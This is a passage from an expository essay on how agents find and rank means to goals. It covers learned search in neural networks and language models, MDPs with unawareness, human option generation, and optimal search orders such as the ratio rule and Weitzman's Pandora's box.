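An agent that needed new heuristics for every goal would get little benefit from a search procedure that accepted many goals. Wentworth argues that an agent can avoid this problem by using relaxation to generate heuristics as needed. It can also reuse old heuristics, because they usually depend much more on the environment than on the goal. For example, a busy person can start by finding a free slot whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a trip to the cinema. For someone with plenty of free time, this would be a poor place to start, whatever they were planning.

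The first of his two reasons is that an environment has stable constraints that apply to almost everything anyone might do there. People can move only so fast and carry only so much, they have limited time and money, and the law applies to all their projects. The same few constraints tend to be the tight ones (for much the same reason that very different agents often want the same resources), so relaxing the others gives similar heuristics for many goals.

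His second reason relies on what he calls natural abstraction. Distant parts of the world mostly affect each other through a few summary quantities, because noise wipes out the finer detail. For example, the traveller's client will notice when she arrives but not which seat she had on the coach. An agent can therefore serve many goals by attending to these summaries.

The first reason is easier to check and explains the examples well, but both examples compare fairly similar goals. Lang's summary of the post adds the qualification "at least for similar types of goals", such as reaching one city or another. The claim is too strong without that qualification. Distance to the exit helps anyone who wants to leave a maze, wherever they start, but it doesn't help a cleaner who has to sweep every passage.

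A heuristic can also fail when the constraint behind it is missing. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues had the language model GPT-OSS-20B move through grids to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Another grid had two equally short routes to the goal, with a useless key on one of them. The model picked up that key in 67.3% of runs, and it reached the goal slightly less often than when there was no key (71.4% against 75.5%).

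Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with goals, since collecting keys is common in games. The instructions may also have contributed, because they explained at length how keys and doors work. Fetching a key is useful only when there is a locked door to open.

### The argument that trained systems will learn to search

Wentworth expects AI systems to acquire retargetable search through training, even if nobody builds it in. His argument has five premises:

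1. Training favours compact solutions as well as successful ones. If a solution needs fewer of a network's parameters, the rest are free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to find one.
2. A system that meets many kinds of problem in training has to be general to do well.
3. A system that must be both compact and general will tend to have a few general parts instead of many specialised ones.
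4. General search can be efficient, because relaxation generates heuristics for new problems and many heuristics work for more than one goal.
5. Search works better when it can call itself on subproblems. One retargetable procedure can do this more compactly than a separate procedure for each subproblem.

He adds that the network must be able to represent such a procedure and that its training must be varied enough. In the comments, Thane Ruthenis offered another reason, which Wentworth accepted. Agents often face unfamiliar situations where memorised responses fail, and this directly favours agents that can work out new responses.

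Ivan Vendrov had disputed the first premise a few days earlier in *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022). He argues that the appeal to compactness ignores the time and memory a program needs to run. A short program that tries every possibility may take longer than the age of the universe. Gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, adjusts the parameters of a computation whose size is already fixed. In Vendrov's example, the network is limited to fifty sequential steps and 100 kilobytes of working memory. Whatever it uses to compare candidates is unavailable for other purposes, so training may instead produce a loose collection of rules that map situations directly to actions.

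Vendrov and Wentworth partly use different definitions of search. Vendrov means evaluating a number of candidates before returning the best, and he thinks people do rather little of it. Wentworth's definition covers any method that solves a wide range of problems, however few candidates it examines. Vendrov also allows that search might still work better than a bundle of learned rules in domains with few regularities, such as randomised mazes, where there are no shortcuts to learn.

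After reading Wentworth's reply, Vendrov conceded part of the argument. In a comment on Wentworth's post, he called the existence of general methods for generating heuristics a strong argument, and said he now found it substantially more likely that networks would learn something like A*. He accepted the premise about subproblems only for recurrent networks, which run the same computation repeatedly, and not for transformers, the type behind today's language models. And he still rejected the first premise. In his view, gradient descent generalises well because it favours small parameter values, which is different from favouring short programs. (Lucius Bushnaq replied that the two might turn out to be nearly equivalent.)

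### Networks that plan in a puzzle game

The clearest evidence of learned search comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that had learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of how the game works. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. The probes could predict whether a box would later leave a square, and in which direction, from that square's part of the activity alone.

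Together, these predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. Its plans also improved when the researchers made it wait five moves before acting.

To test whether the network used these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They altered the network's internal activity to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as used. The agent then took the long route in 90% to 99% of trials, depending on which layer they altered. When the route was for a box, the alteration worked in 56% to 81% of trials. Random alterations of similar size worked at most about a third of the time on average.

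Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, analyzed a network of the same design and identified much of its mechanism. The network stores future moves in 59 of its internal channels. Learned connections extend a path one square at a time. When the path meets a wall, a negative signal travels back along it and erases the last few steps, so another path can take over. Preventing these 59 channels from carrying information between moves cut the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while doing the same to 37 other channels cut it by 10.5%.

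Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist, meaning trained systems that pursue goals by their own internal reasoning. That seems right for this network, and it counts against the view that gradient descent never produces search. But Vendrov was readiest to expect search in a case like this, where a recurrent network plays varied puzzles with few shortcuts. The network is retargetable only in a narrow sense, since it can handle new arrangements of boxes and targets but cannot take on a different kind of goal. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a non-recurrent Sokoban network, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

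### How far ahead language models plan

Language models accept almost any goal that can be put into words, so they look retargetable from the outside. It is harder to establish whether they search internally. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, count a model as planning only if it internally represents a future word, and that representation causes it both to produce the word and to prepare for it in the words that come before. For example, a model planning to say "accountant" has to choose "an" rather than "a" first. Of the Qwen-3 models they examined internally, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did this reliably. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early but did not shape the line to lead up to it, although earlier research had found that Claude 3.5 Haiku does.

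Similarly, in *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) could read the coming rhyme from larger models' activity at the end of a couplet's first line. They then replaced that activity with activity from a couplet with a different rhyme. Only Gemma-3-27B often switched to the new rhyme, in up to 63% of completions. The largest Qwen and Llama models they tested hardly ever did, so a model does not always use a plan that researchers can read from its activity.

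*The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measured how many steps a model can learn to plan without writing them out. In its task, several equally long paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to name the first step on the path to a given target. The model gets credit only for the right answer and no help with the steps in between. A small transformer trained from scratch planned three steps ahead, fine-tuned GPT-4o planned five, and GPT-5.4, given only a few examples, planned seven.

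Models trained directly on six-step problems never did better than chance, even though each extra step here only repeats the same computation and a compact recursive procedure should have worked at any depth. Models trained on five-step problems could solve some problems with up to eight steps, so they had learned something reusable. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers planned at least fifteen steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard problems. So a network may be able to run a search that training on hard problems alone would not find. Wentworth's five premises don't address this difficulty.

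Models can avoid much of this limit by writing out their reasoning. Models that Xu and colleagues trained to do so solved twenty-step problems after only twenty training updates. But the written steps may not follow a longer plan, since *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) reports that models plan only a short way ahead while they write.

In their main experiment, Arghal and colleagues tested such a model as an agent. They ran GPT-OSS-20B ten times on each of 300 grids, from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares, and compared its moves with the best moves found by A*. It chose a best move 97% of the time on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. It always chose a best move when there were no obstacles, but did so only two-thirds of the time in the densest mazes.

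The researchers also trained a decoder to predict the model's next ten moves from its internal activity. Before the model had reasoned in writing, the decoder got the first move right 40% of the time and all of the first four right 13% of the time. Random guessing would get all four right 0.4% of the time. After the reasoning, the decoder did better on the first move (54%) but worse on the first four (9%). Beyond about eight moves, it almost always failed. This suggests that the model has a rough, short plan that narrows to the next move as it reasons. However, the researchers did not alter the activity, so they haven't shown that the plan guides the moves.

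In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested three models, including GPT-OSS-20B, on 5 × 5 grids where the agent sees only the neighbouring squares and remembers what it has seen. They scored each move by the length of the shortest path that would remain if every unseen square were open, which is a relaxed problem. A linear probe could usually pick out the best move from the model's activity, even when the agent had to go round a known obstacle and Manhattan distance favoured the wrong move.

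The models often did not use this information. In 34% to 58% of situations, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move but the model chose a worse one. The reverse happened in fewer than 2%. A probe may pick up information that plays no part in a model's choices, so Luo and colleagues also altered the activity in a way meant to favour the better action. On a simulated shopping site, this raised one model's average score from 0.358 to 0.452. At least some of these agents' poor choices therefore came from failing to act on a ranking they already had.

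## Discovering means the agent does not yet know of

Means-ends analysis and constraint relaxation both choose among actions that the agent already knows, so neither can cure unawareness.

The traveller's ignorance about the coach is easier to deal with. She doesn't know whether it will arrive by noon, but she can look up its record, estimate the odds, or get on and see. She can do none of this for her colleague's car, because it hasn't occurred to her that she could travel in it.

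### Exploring for new actions

Researchers often model learning by trial and error as a Markov decision process. The process consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, a probability *P*(*s*, *s′*, *a*) that action *a* takes the agent from state *s* to state *s′*, and a reward *R*(*s*, *s′*, *a*) for that step. The probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent may have to learn *P* and *R* from experience, but the standard model assumes that it knows every action.

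Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, drop this assumption. Their agent starts out aware of only some of its actions but knows that there may be others, since otherwise it would have no reason to look. In every state it can also explore, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. In chess, exploring corresponds to thinking, and a player who thinks without finding a new move has lost time.

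They regard unknown states as a smaller problem, because an agent that knows its actions can use standard methods to decide what to do in an unfamiliar state. For example, in *When a Reinforcement Learning Agent Encounters Unknown Unknowns*, Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025) have the agent give an unforeseen state the average value of the states it already knows, then learn from there.

The difficulty of finding a new action is given by a function *D*(*j*, *t*). This is the chance that the agent finds one on its *t*-th try in a state, if *j* actions remain undiscovered there and the earlier tries found nothing. Halpern and colleagues assume that *D* never falls as *j* rises, since having more actions to find shouldn't make it harder to find one. How it changes with *t* depends on the problem:

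- It rises when someone looks for the power button on a new phone. If there are ten places where the button could be, the chance is 1/10 on the first try, 1/9 on the second and 1 on the tenth.
- It stays constant when the agent tests possible actions at random.
- It falls when someone looks for a proof.

They explain the last case by saying that a mathematician who keeps failing comes to think that no proof exists. This doesn't quite fit the definition, because *D* already assumes that *j* actions are left to find. But *D* can also fall because people tend to try their most promising ideas first, so even if a proof exists, each later idea is less likely to produce it.

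### How quickly the chance of discovery can fall

An agent plays near-optimally if its long-run average reward is close to what it could earn by knowing every action. It may choose how close (ε) and how large a risk of failure to accept (δ). Whether it can learn to play this well depends on *D*(1, *t*), the chance of finding an action when only one is left to find. This is the hardest case because more undiscovered actions never lower the chance.

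Let Ψ(*T*) be the sum *D*(1, 1) + *D*(1, 2) + … + *D*(1, *T*). Halpern and colleagues proved when learning is possible, and Rong, Halpern and Saxena (2020), in *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics*, give the exact condition for learning in polynomial time:

- If Ψ(*T*) has a finite limit as *T* grows, and *D*(1, *t*) is always below 1, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play.
- If Ψ(*T*) grows without limit, an agent can learn to play near-optimally, though perhaps very slowly.
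- It can do this in polynomial time if and only if there are constants *m*₁ > 0 and *m*₂ such that Ψ(*T*) ≥ *m*₁ ln *T* + *m*₂ for all *T* > 0.

Polynomial time here means the number of steps is at most a polynomial in the number of states, the number of actions, 1/ε, 1/δ and the time a good policy needs to yield its reward. If Ψ(*T*) grows only as fast as *m*₁ ln(ln *T* + 1) + *m*₂, learning takes exponential time.

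The impossibility result applies when there are at least two states and an undiscovered action could beat every action the agent knows of. (With a single state, it also holds if the sum of *D*(*j*, *t*) is finite, where *j* is the number of undiscovered actions.) The result holds even if the agent knows how many actions there are and what the highest reward is.

The sum matters because the chance of still missing the last action after *T* tries is

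(1 − *D*(1, 1)) × (1 − *D*(1, 2)) × … × (1 − *D*(1, *T*)).

Since 1 − *x* is never more than *e*⁻*ˣ*, this product is at most *e* to the power −Ψ(*T*). If Ψ grows without limit, the chance of missing the action shrinks to zero. If Ψ has a finite limit and no single try is certain to succeed, the product stays above some fixed positive number however long the agent explores.

In an example from Halpern and colleagues, *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1)². The sum 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … never reaches 0.65, and the chance of still missing the action after *T* tries is (*T* + 2)/(2(*T* + 1)). This stays above a half however long the agent keeps trying, even though the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what that action would earn. If *D*(1, *t*) = 1/(*t* + 1) instead, the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … grows without limit, roughly as ln *T*, and the chance of still missing the action is 1/(*T* +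 1). The table compares these with a constant chance of 1 in 20.

| Tries so far | Still missing if *D* = 1/(*t* + 1)² | Still missing if *D* = 1/(*t* + 1) | Still missing if *D* = 1/20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 50% | 95% |
| 9 | 55% | 10% | 63% |
| 99 | 50.5% | 1% | 0.6% |
| 999 | 50.05% | 0.1% | almost 0% |

Exponential time is too long to be practical. By the bound above, an agent is sure to miss the action at most 1% of the time once Ψ(*T*) reaches ln 100, or about 4.6. That takes 100 tries if Ψ(*T*) = ln *T*, but *e*⁹⁹, or about 10⁴³, if Ψ(*T*) = ln(ln *T* + 1).

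However, an agent can't tell from experience which case it is in, because the limit of Ψ depends on what *D* does in the long run. A chance that follows 1/(*t* + 1) for the first million tries could fall much faster afterwards. For somebody with three hours to spare, the first few rows of the table matter more than the limit. After nine tries, a constant chance of 1 in 20 is the worst of the three, although it is the best in the long run.

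The results also depend on the assumption that having more actions to find doesn't make it harder to find one. Halpern and colleagues drop this assumption in an example where *D*(*j*, *t*) = 1/(*t* + *j*) and the actions' rewards go up to the number of actions. An agent that knows an upper bound on that number can find all the actions, with high probability, in polynomial time. Without such a bound, an agent can explore for any length of time, find nothing, and still be earning only a tenth of what it could, because a long run of failures is what it should expect if many actions remain.

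### The URMAX algorithm

URMAX learns to play near-optimally whenever that is possible. It extends RMAX, an earlier algorithm by Ronen Brafman and Moshe Tennenholtz for agents that know all their actions. RMAX first treats every action the agent hasn't tried often enough as if it gave the highest possible reward. The best policy under that assumption leads the agent to those actions, and after enough trials RMAX replaces the assumption with what the agent observed. So in each round the agent either does nearly as well as possible or is likely to learn something.

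URMAX treats exploring as one more action to try:

1. It guesses the number of states *N*, the number of actions, the highest reward and the time a good policy needs to pay off.
2. It runs RMAX with these guesses, and counts exploring in a given state as untried until the agent has done it *K*₀ times there. *K*₀ is the smallest number for which Ψ(*K*₀) ≥ ln(4*N*/δ).
3. After that, it sets the reward for exploring in that state to minus infinity, so the agent stops exploring there.
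4. If the agent finds more states, more actions or a higher reward than it guessed, it abandons the round. Otherwise it follows the policy it has worked out for a set number of steps.
5. It raises all the guesses by one and starts again.

With one state and δ = 0.05, for example, Ψ has to reach ln 80, or about 4.38. That takes 88 tries if the chance of discovery is always 1 in 20, and 121 tries if it is 1/(*t* + 1). If it is 1/(*t* + 1)², no number of tries is enough.

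So URMAX doesn't need to know how many states or actions there are, the highest reward, or how long a good policy takes to yield its rewards. But it does need to know *D*(1, *t*), which is a lot to know about actions the agent has never thought of. It also never stops running, and the agent can't tell when its guesses have become large enough. The guarantee covers average reward over a long future, so it does little for an agent with a deadline.

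Rong and colleagues tested URMAX on a simulated humanoid robot with 20 joint motors that had to get from the centre of an arena to its edge, five metres away. They divided joint positions and time into steps, and an action was a sequence of four joint settings lasting about half a second. At the finer of two levels there were 3²⁴, or about 282 billion, possible actions, nearly all of which made the robot fall over. After 24 hours of testing actions at random, the program had found 89 useful ones at this level and 131 at the coarser level.

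In a third run, the program had hints from a human expert, such as the directions in which joints move when people walk. It found 180 useful actions, and its best gait was faster than those in the other two runs. Across all three runs, the robot found more than 15 ways of reaching the edge without falling. The fastest was to walk backwards at 0.084 metres per second, about a quarter of the best known speed for that robot. A program that only tried random sequences moved the robot 0.34 metres before it fell.

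Each condition was run only once, so the difference between 89 and 180 may be partly due to luck. But the theory also predicts that a teacher should help a great deal. A teacher can keep the chance of discovery above some minimum no matter how many tries have failed, which rules out the worst cases. The time needed then depends on the number of useful actions, whereas with random testing it depends on the number of possible actions. Rong and colleagues note that bad hints made the robot do worse than random testing.

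### When to stop using known options and look for new ones

URMAX explores each state a fixed number of times and then stops. If every search uses up resources, an agent might do better to try the means it already knows and look for new ones only if those fall short.

Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for "Arms"*, work out the best way for an agent to search for options it doesn't yet know of. In each period, the agent either uses a known option, which brings a payoff and some information about that option, or pays to search, which brings a random set of new options. It can't aim the search at a particular unknown option.

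The solution gives every known option an index, which the economists take from earlier work by Gittins and Jones (1974):

index = max over τ of E[Σ γ*ˢ* *uₛ*] ÷ E[Σ γ*ˢ*].

Here *uₛ* is the payoff from the option's *s*-th use, counting from zero, γ is a number below 1 that makes later payoffs count for less, and τ is a rule for when to stop using the option. The sums run from *s* = 0 to τ − 1. The index is the best average payoff per period that the agent can expect from using the option for a while. Searching also has an index, which includes the cost of the search and the best use of whatever the agent finds. In every period, the agent should do whatever has the highest index.

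Whether the agent may return to its known options after a search depends on whether searches become more or less promising. If each search is at least as promising as the last, the agent never needs to go back. It searched because searching looked at least as good as any known option. The indexes of those options haven't changed, since it hasn't used them, and the index of searching hasn't fallen. If searches become less promising, the agent may return to the old options when the new ones disappoint and searching has become worse. In that case, the agent can also decide about each search as if it were the last it would ever make, which makes the decision much simpler.

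Discovery probably gets harder for the traveller as she searches, because the journey planner on her phone lists the best connections first. So she should keep the coach in mind while she looks at the next page of results. Someone who can hail a taxi from a steady stream of similar ones has no such reason to remember those already rejected.

A better chance of finding something doesn't always justify a search. If the next page becomes more likely to list slow buses, but those buses are worth less than the search itself, the higher chance adds nothing to the index of searching, even though she might end up taking one.

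*Sequential Learning with Endogenous Consideration Sets* (Pavan and Fershtman, 2020) applies this to online shopping, in a simple version where one look reveals what an option is worth and each new option takes more effort to find than the one before. The indexes then amount to reservation values, which are also useful for ranking known means. The paper shows that shoppers who reach a result further down the list are more likely to click on it and buy straight away. The next search would take more effort by then, so an option doesn't have to be as good to be preferable to searching further.

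An agent often doesn't know how many options are left to discover. In Fershtman and Pavan's slides for *Searching for Arms*, a buyer is unsure how many suppliers exist, and a search finds each remaining supplier with probability ρ. Suppose the buyer's beliefs about the total follow a Poisson distribution, a standard distribution for counts, with mean 10, and ρ is one half. The expected number still undiscovered is 10 before the first search, 5 after it and 2.5 after the second, whatever the searches found. The buyer therefore becomes more patient with poor service from existing suppliers after each search. If the buyer's beliefs are more spread out than a Poisson distribution, in a sense the slides define exactly, finding many suppliers is a sign that many more exist, and the buyer becomes less patient.

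The index rule requires that using one option reveals nothing about the others or about what a search would find. This condition often fails for means to the same end. If the traveller hears that the motorway is blocked, then the coach, the taxi and any lift she might find all become worse options. She then needs a more complicated rule, though the general advice to compare a search with the best known option still seems sensible.

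### Which options come to mind

People faced with a decision usually think of only a few options. Johnson and Raab (2003), in *Take The First*, studied how people generate these options, in what order, and how good their choices are. They showed attacking situations to handball players and asked what the player with the ball could do. About 60% of participants chose the first option they had thought of. Johnson and Raab suggest that in a familiar task people generate two or three options, starting with a good one, and usually take the first.

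This could work well for experts, whose experience brings good options to mind early. In *When do expert decision makers trust their intuition?*, Medvegy, Raab and colleagues (2022) asked chess players at three skill levels to choose a move quickly, then to name other candidate moves and their best choice. The less skilled players were more vulnerable in short-term, tactical situations. *When to blink and when to think* reports that, among 54 handball players, those who preferred intuition made faster and better choices than those who preferred to deliberate. But the experts in that group were also more intuitive, so skill may explain both the preference for intuition and the better choices.

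Morris, Phillips and colleagues argue in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that people use different information to think of options and to choose between them. On this view, options come to mind because they have been good in the past, and people then judge those few options by how well they suit the present situation.

In the first study, participants imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist, had seeds or needed much chewing. They had 30 seconds to choose a dinner. They then listed every food they had considered, and rated each one on how much they liked it in general and how well it suited the situation. The analysis covered 185 people. Of the foods that came to mind, 66% scored above the midpoint of the scale for general liking and 13% below it. For suitability, the figures were 49% and 33%. But of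 the foods that people chose, 85% were above the midpoint for suitability and 3% below. A third study found that general liking was a better predictor of which foods came to mind than how often people ate them.

These results rely on people remembering what they had considered. People may also know more dinners they like than dinners they don't, so liked foods could come up often for that reason alone.

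Later experiments avoided the second problem by using a fixed set of options with random values. Participants first learned how many points, from 1 to 12, each month of the year was worth. They then had 25 seconds to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet. The researchers told them the points were irrelevant to this task, but months with more points still came to mind more often. The points had no significant effect on which of the months that came to mind people chose.

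The effect was small. Under the fitted model for the first of these experiments, with 324 people, a month worth 12 points had about 40% higher odds of coming to mind than a month worth 1 point. In the pre-registered replication, with 373 people, the figure was about 26%. People were also somewhat more likely to think of the very worst months. In a larger experiment, half of the 1,787 people learned months that lost points, and for them the number of points made no clear difference. So past value probably influences which options people think of, but other things, such as memory for relevant features, must matter too.

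Relying on past value can still be efficient. Morris and colleagues simulated an agent with 1,000 possible actions. It could look up their past values instantly but needed one unit of time to work out each one's current value. Acting took 25 units, and the agent had 1,025 units in total, enough to evaluate every action and act once, or to act 41 times using past values alone. Unless past and current values matched perfectly, the agent did best by considering between 2 and 12 actions with good past values, depending on how closely past and current values agreed.

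The disadvantage is that the agent tends to miss a means that has rarely been useful before but would be ideal now. This may be why the traveller doesn't think of getting a lift. She knows that people give each other lifts, but she normally goes to meetings by train, so lifts have rarely been useful to her. Unlike someone who has never heard of an action, she has all the parts of the idea but hasn't put them together.

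### Where new options come from

None of this explains how anyone comes up with a new option. Halpern and colleagues say that they are deliberately vague about what exploring involves, since an agent may picture the space of possible actions differently as it learns. For example, a mathematician looking for a proof is in principle searching through English texts, but she thinks she is looking for proof techniques. In Fershtman and Pavan's model, options arrive at random. Smaldino and Richerson (2012), in *The Origins of Options*, make the same complaint about models of sequential search in general. These models cover the choice between continuing to search and taking the best option so far, but not how new options arise.

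An agent finds means partly by leaving other possible actions out of consideration. *Why we should talk about option generation in decision-making research* points out that a person could do almost infinitely many things at any moment, but doesn't see most of them as options. It proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that people who are more open to experience may apply weaker constraints and so see more options.

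Generating options seems to take more than retrieving them from memory. Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015) came to this conclusion in *Option generation in decision making*, after giving people three loosely defined decision problems and tests of memory, mental control and the ability to produce many ideas. The traveller, for example, has no memory of ever using the colleague's empty seat, so she has to work out that option from several facts.

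The walking robot's hints show two more specific sources of candidate means. One hint was that if an action is useful, its mirror image, with left and right exchanged, probably is too. An agent can generate candidates by varying means that already work. The other hints came from a person who knew how to walk.

Advice can even introduce something the agent had no concept of. In *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness* (2019), an agent learns of unforeseen factors from an expert, whereas Halpern and colleagues' agent has to find new actions by chance as it explores. The 2019 agent learned to act optimally in problems with about a million states, compared with about a thousand in the earlier work, partly because it also used the problems' structure.

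To get advice like this, the traveller has to ask a suitable question. Ringing the office to ask whether the ten o'clock coach is usually on time will only tell her about the coach, but if she asks how everyone else is getting to the meeting, someone may mention the colleague with the car.

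## Ranking means by chance of success, cost and payoff

The traveller with several candidate means has to decide which to try first. Suppose she needs a ticket for the ten o'clock coach. The queue at the ticket office takes ten minutes and gets her one with probability 0.9. The ticket machine takes two minutes and works with probability 0.3. If she ranked them by chance of success alone, she would join the queue first. But she can try the machine first and join the queue if it fails, which is quicker on average.

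### When any success will do

A ticket from the machine is as good as one from the office, so she can stop as soon as she has either. If the two succeed or fail independently, the order doesn't change her chance of ending up with nothing, which is 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 either way. It only changes the expected time:

- Office first: 10 + 0.1 × 2 = 10.2 minutes.
- Machine first: 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9 minutes.

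Herbert Simon and Joseph Kadane solved the general problem in 1975. Their example, retold in Geiger and Barnett's *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches* (1991), is a hunt for buried treasure. The digger knows the chance of finding a chest at each spot and the cost of digging there, and wants to find one chest at the lowest cost. If the digger can dig in any order, the best order follows the ratio rule and starts with the means that has the highest probability of success per unit of cost, *p*/*c*.

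Geiger and Barnett prove this by swapping neighbours. Take any list of means and pick two that are next to each other, with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂ and costs *c*₁ and *c*₂. Swapping them makes no difference to the means before them. It makes no difference to the means after them either, because the agent gets that far only if both fail, which is equally likely in either order. So only the expected cost of the pair matters:

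- First, then second: *c*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*c*₂
- Second, then first: *c*₂ + (1 − *p*₂)*c*₁

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *p*₂*c*₁ − *p*₁*c*₂. The first order therefore has the lower expected cost exactly when *p*₁*c*₂ > *p*₂*c*₁, or equivalently *p*₁/*c*₁ > *p*₂/*c*₂. Any list that isn't in descending order of *p*/*c* contains a neighbouring pair in the wrong order, and swapping that pair lowers the expected cost. Repeated swaps sort the list, so no order has a lower expected cost than the sorted one.

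The machine scores 0.3/2 = 0.15 and the office 0.9/10 = 0.09. Each score depends only on the means itself, as Barnett and Cohen (1983) point out in *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems*, so an agent that keeps discovering new means can score each one and insert it into the list without reordering the rest. For example, if the traveller realises she could ask the driver, which would take four minutes and work half the time, that option scores 0.5/4 = 0.125 and goes between the machine and the office.

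She doesn't need precise probabilities either. She should try the machine before the office as long as it works more than 18% of the time. If she tries it first and it works only 10% of the time, she takes 11 minutes on average instead of 10.2.

The rule can fail when a failed attempt leaves something to undo. Suppose the machine is across the station and she needs two minutes to walk back. Trying it first then takes 2 + 0.7 × (2 + 10) = 10.4 minutes on average, so she should start with the office. Barnett and Cohen give a fast method for finding the best order in such cases, but adding a new means can change the order of the others. This is because the agent never has to undo a failed attempt at the last means on the list, and a new means can change which one should be last. If the cost of switching also depends on which means comes next, as walking times do, the problem becomes at least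 as hard as a version of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities. Nobody knows a fast method that always solves it.

The simple rule also assumes that the agent can try the means in any order, and tries each only once.

### When some successes are worth more

The ratio rule doesn't apply if one success is better than another. For example, the traveller hasn't yet chosen the coach but has heard from the office that a colleague is driving to the meeting. If she rings the coach company, she is certain to get a seat, which is worth £10 to her after the fare. If she rings the colleague, she has a 0.2 chance of a lift, which is worth £30 because it is free and they can prepare for the meeting on the way. Each call takes £1 worth of her time, and the coach company will hold her seat while she makes the other call.

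The coach is the safer option and is worth more on average (£10 against £6). Even so, she should ring the colleague first.

Weitzman (1979) explained why in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*. In his model, an agent called Pandora faces closed boxes. Each contains an unknown payoff, and she has to pay to open a box and see what is in it. She can open as many as she likes but keeps only one payoff. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value, *z*, the payoff in hand at which she is indifferent between stopping and paying to open that box. If she already has *z*, opening the box gains her nothing when its payoff *X* is below *z*, and gains her *X* − *z* when it is above. So *z* solves

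*c* = E[max(*X* − *z*, 0)],

which means that the cost of looking equals the expected excess of the payoff over *z*. The best strategy is then:

1. Calculate *z* for every option.
2. Examine the option with the highest *z*.
3. Stop when the best payoff in hand exceeds every remaining *z*, and take it. Otherwise go back to step 2.

For the coach, 10 − *z* = 1, so *z* = 9. For the lift, 0.2 × (30 − *z*) = 1, so *z* = 25. The two orders compare as follows:

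- Colleague first: −1 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × (10 − 1) = £12.20.
- Coach first: −1 − 1 + 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = £12.00.

In the second case she rings the colleague even with a seat in hand, because 25 is more than 10. So in both orders she ends up with the lift if there is one and the coach if there isn't. But if she rings the colleague first, she avoids the £1 call to the coach company whenever she gets the lift, which is a fifth of the time, so she saves 20p on average. Ringing the coach company first never saves her a call, because a £10 seat isn't good enough to end the search.

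In general, an agent should look early at options that might let it stop. How bad an option is when it disappoints doesn't affect this ranking, so *z* would still be 25 if the colleague's refusal came with a £5 voucher. Spreading out the payoffs can raise *z* even if the average stays the same. For example, with a cost of £1, a certain £10 has a reservation value of 9, and an even chance of £20 or nothing has one of 18.

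Weitzman's example involves two research projects that might lead to a cheaper way of making a product. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) uses a version without delays, in which the first project costs 15 and saves either 55 or 100, with equal chances. The second costs 20 and saves 240 with probability 0.2, and nothing otherwise. The first is cheaper, saves more on average, has a better worst case and varies less. But the second has a higher reservation value, 140 compared with 70, and starting with it is worth 78 on average, compared with 75 for starting with the first.

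The ratio rule is a special case. If an option pays *R* with probability *p* and otherwise nothing, its reservation value is

*z* = *R* − *c*/*p*.

When *R* is the same for every option, the option with the highest *p*/*c* also has the highest *z*. The formula also shows when an option isn't worth trying, which the ratio rule doesn't. For the ticket office, *c*/*p* is 10/0.9, or about 11 minutes. If having a ticket would save the traveller less than that, she shouldn't join the queue.

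### Why the rule works, and when it doesn't

Weitzman's proof compares different orders, much like the proof of the ratio rule, but it is longer. Beyhaghi and Cai describe a more intuitive proof that Kleinberg and colleagues published in 2016. It caps each payoff at the option's reservation value, so the seat counts as 9 and the lift as 25. Because the cost of looking equals the expected excess over *z*, paying that cost and keeping the excess is worth the same on average as looking for free and giving up the excess. An agent that finds a payoff above an option's *z* and doesn't take it has paid for an excess that it never collects. No strategy can therefore do better than the expected value of the highest capped payoff, which for the traveller is

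0.2 × 25 + 0.8 × 9 = 12.2.

Weitzman's rule achieves this. If an agent following it finds a payoff above the option's *z*, that payoff also exceeds every remaining *z*, so the agent stops and takes it.

The proof assumes that the agent can continue for as long as continuing is worthwhile. If the traveller has time for only one call, she should ring the coach company, which leaves her with £9 on average instead of £5. Weitzman noticed that a limit on the number of boxes can change the order like this. Deadlines for individual options also complicate the problem, and *A 1/2-Approximation for Pandora's Problem with Deadlines* (2026) offers a simple method that guarantees at least half of the best possible expected result. The method makes a final decision to accept or reject each option immediately after examining it.

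### When one result says something about another

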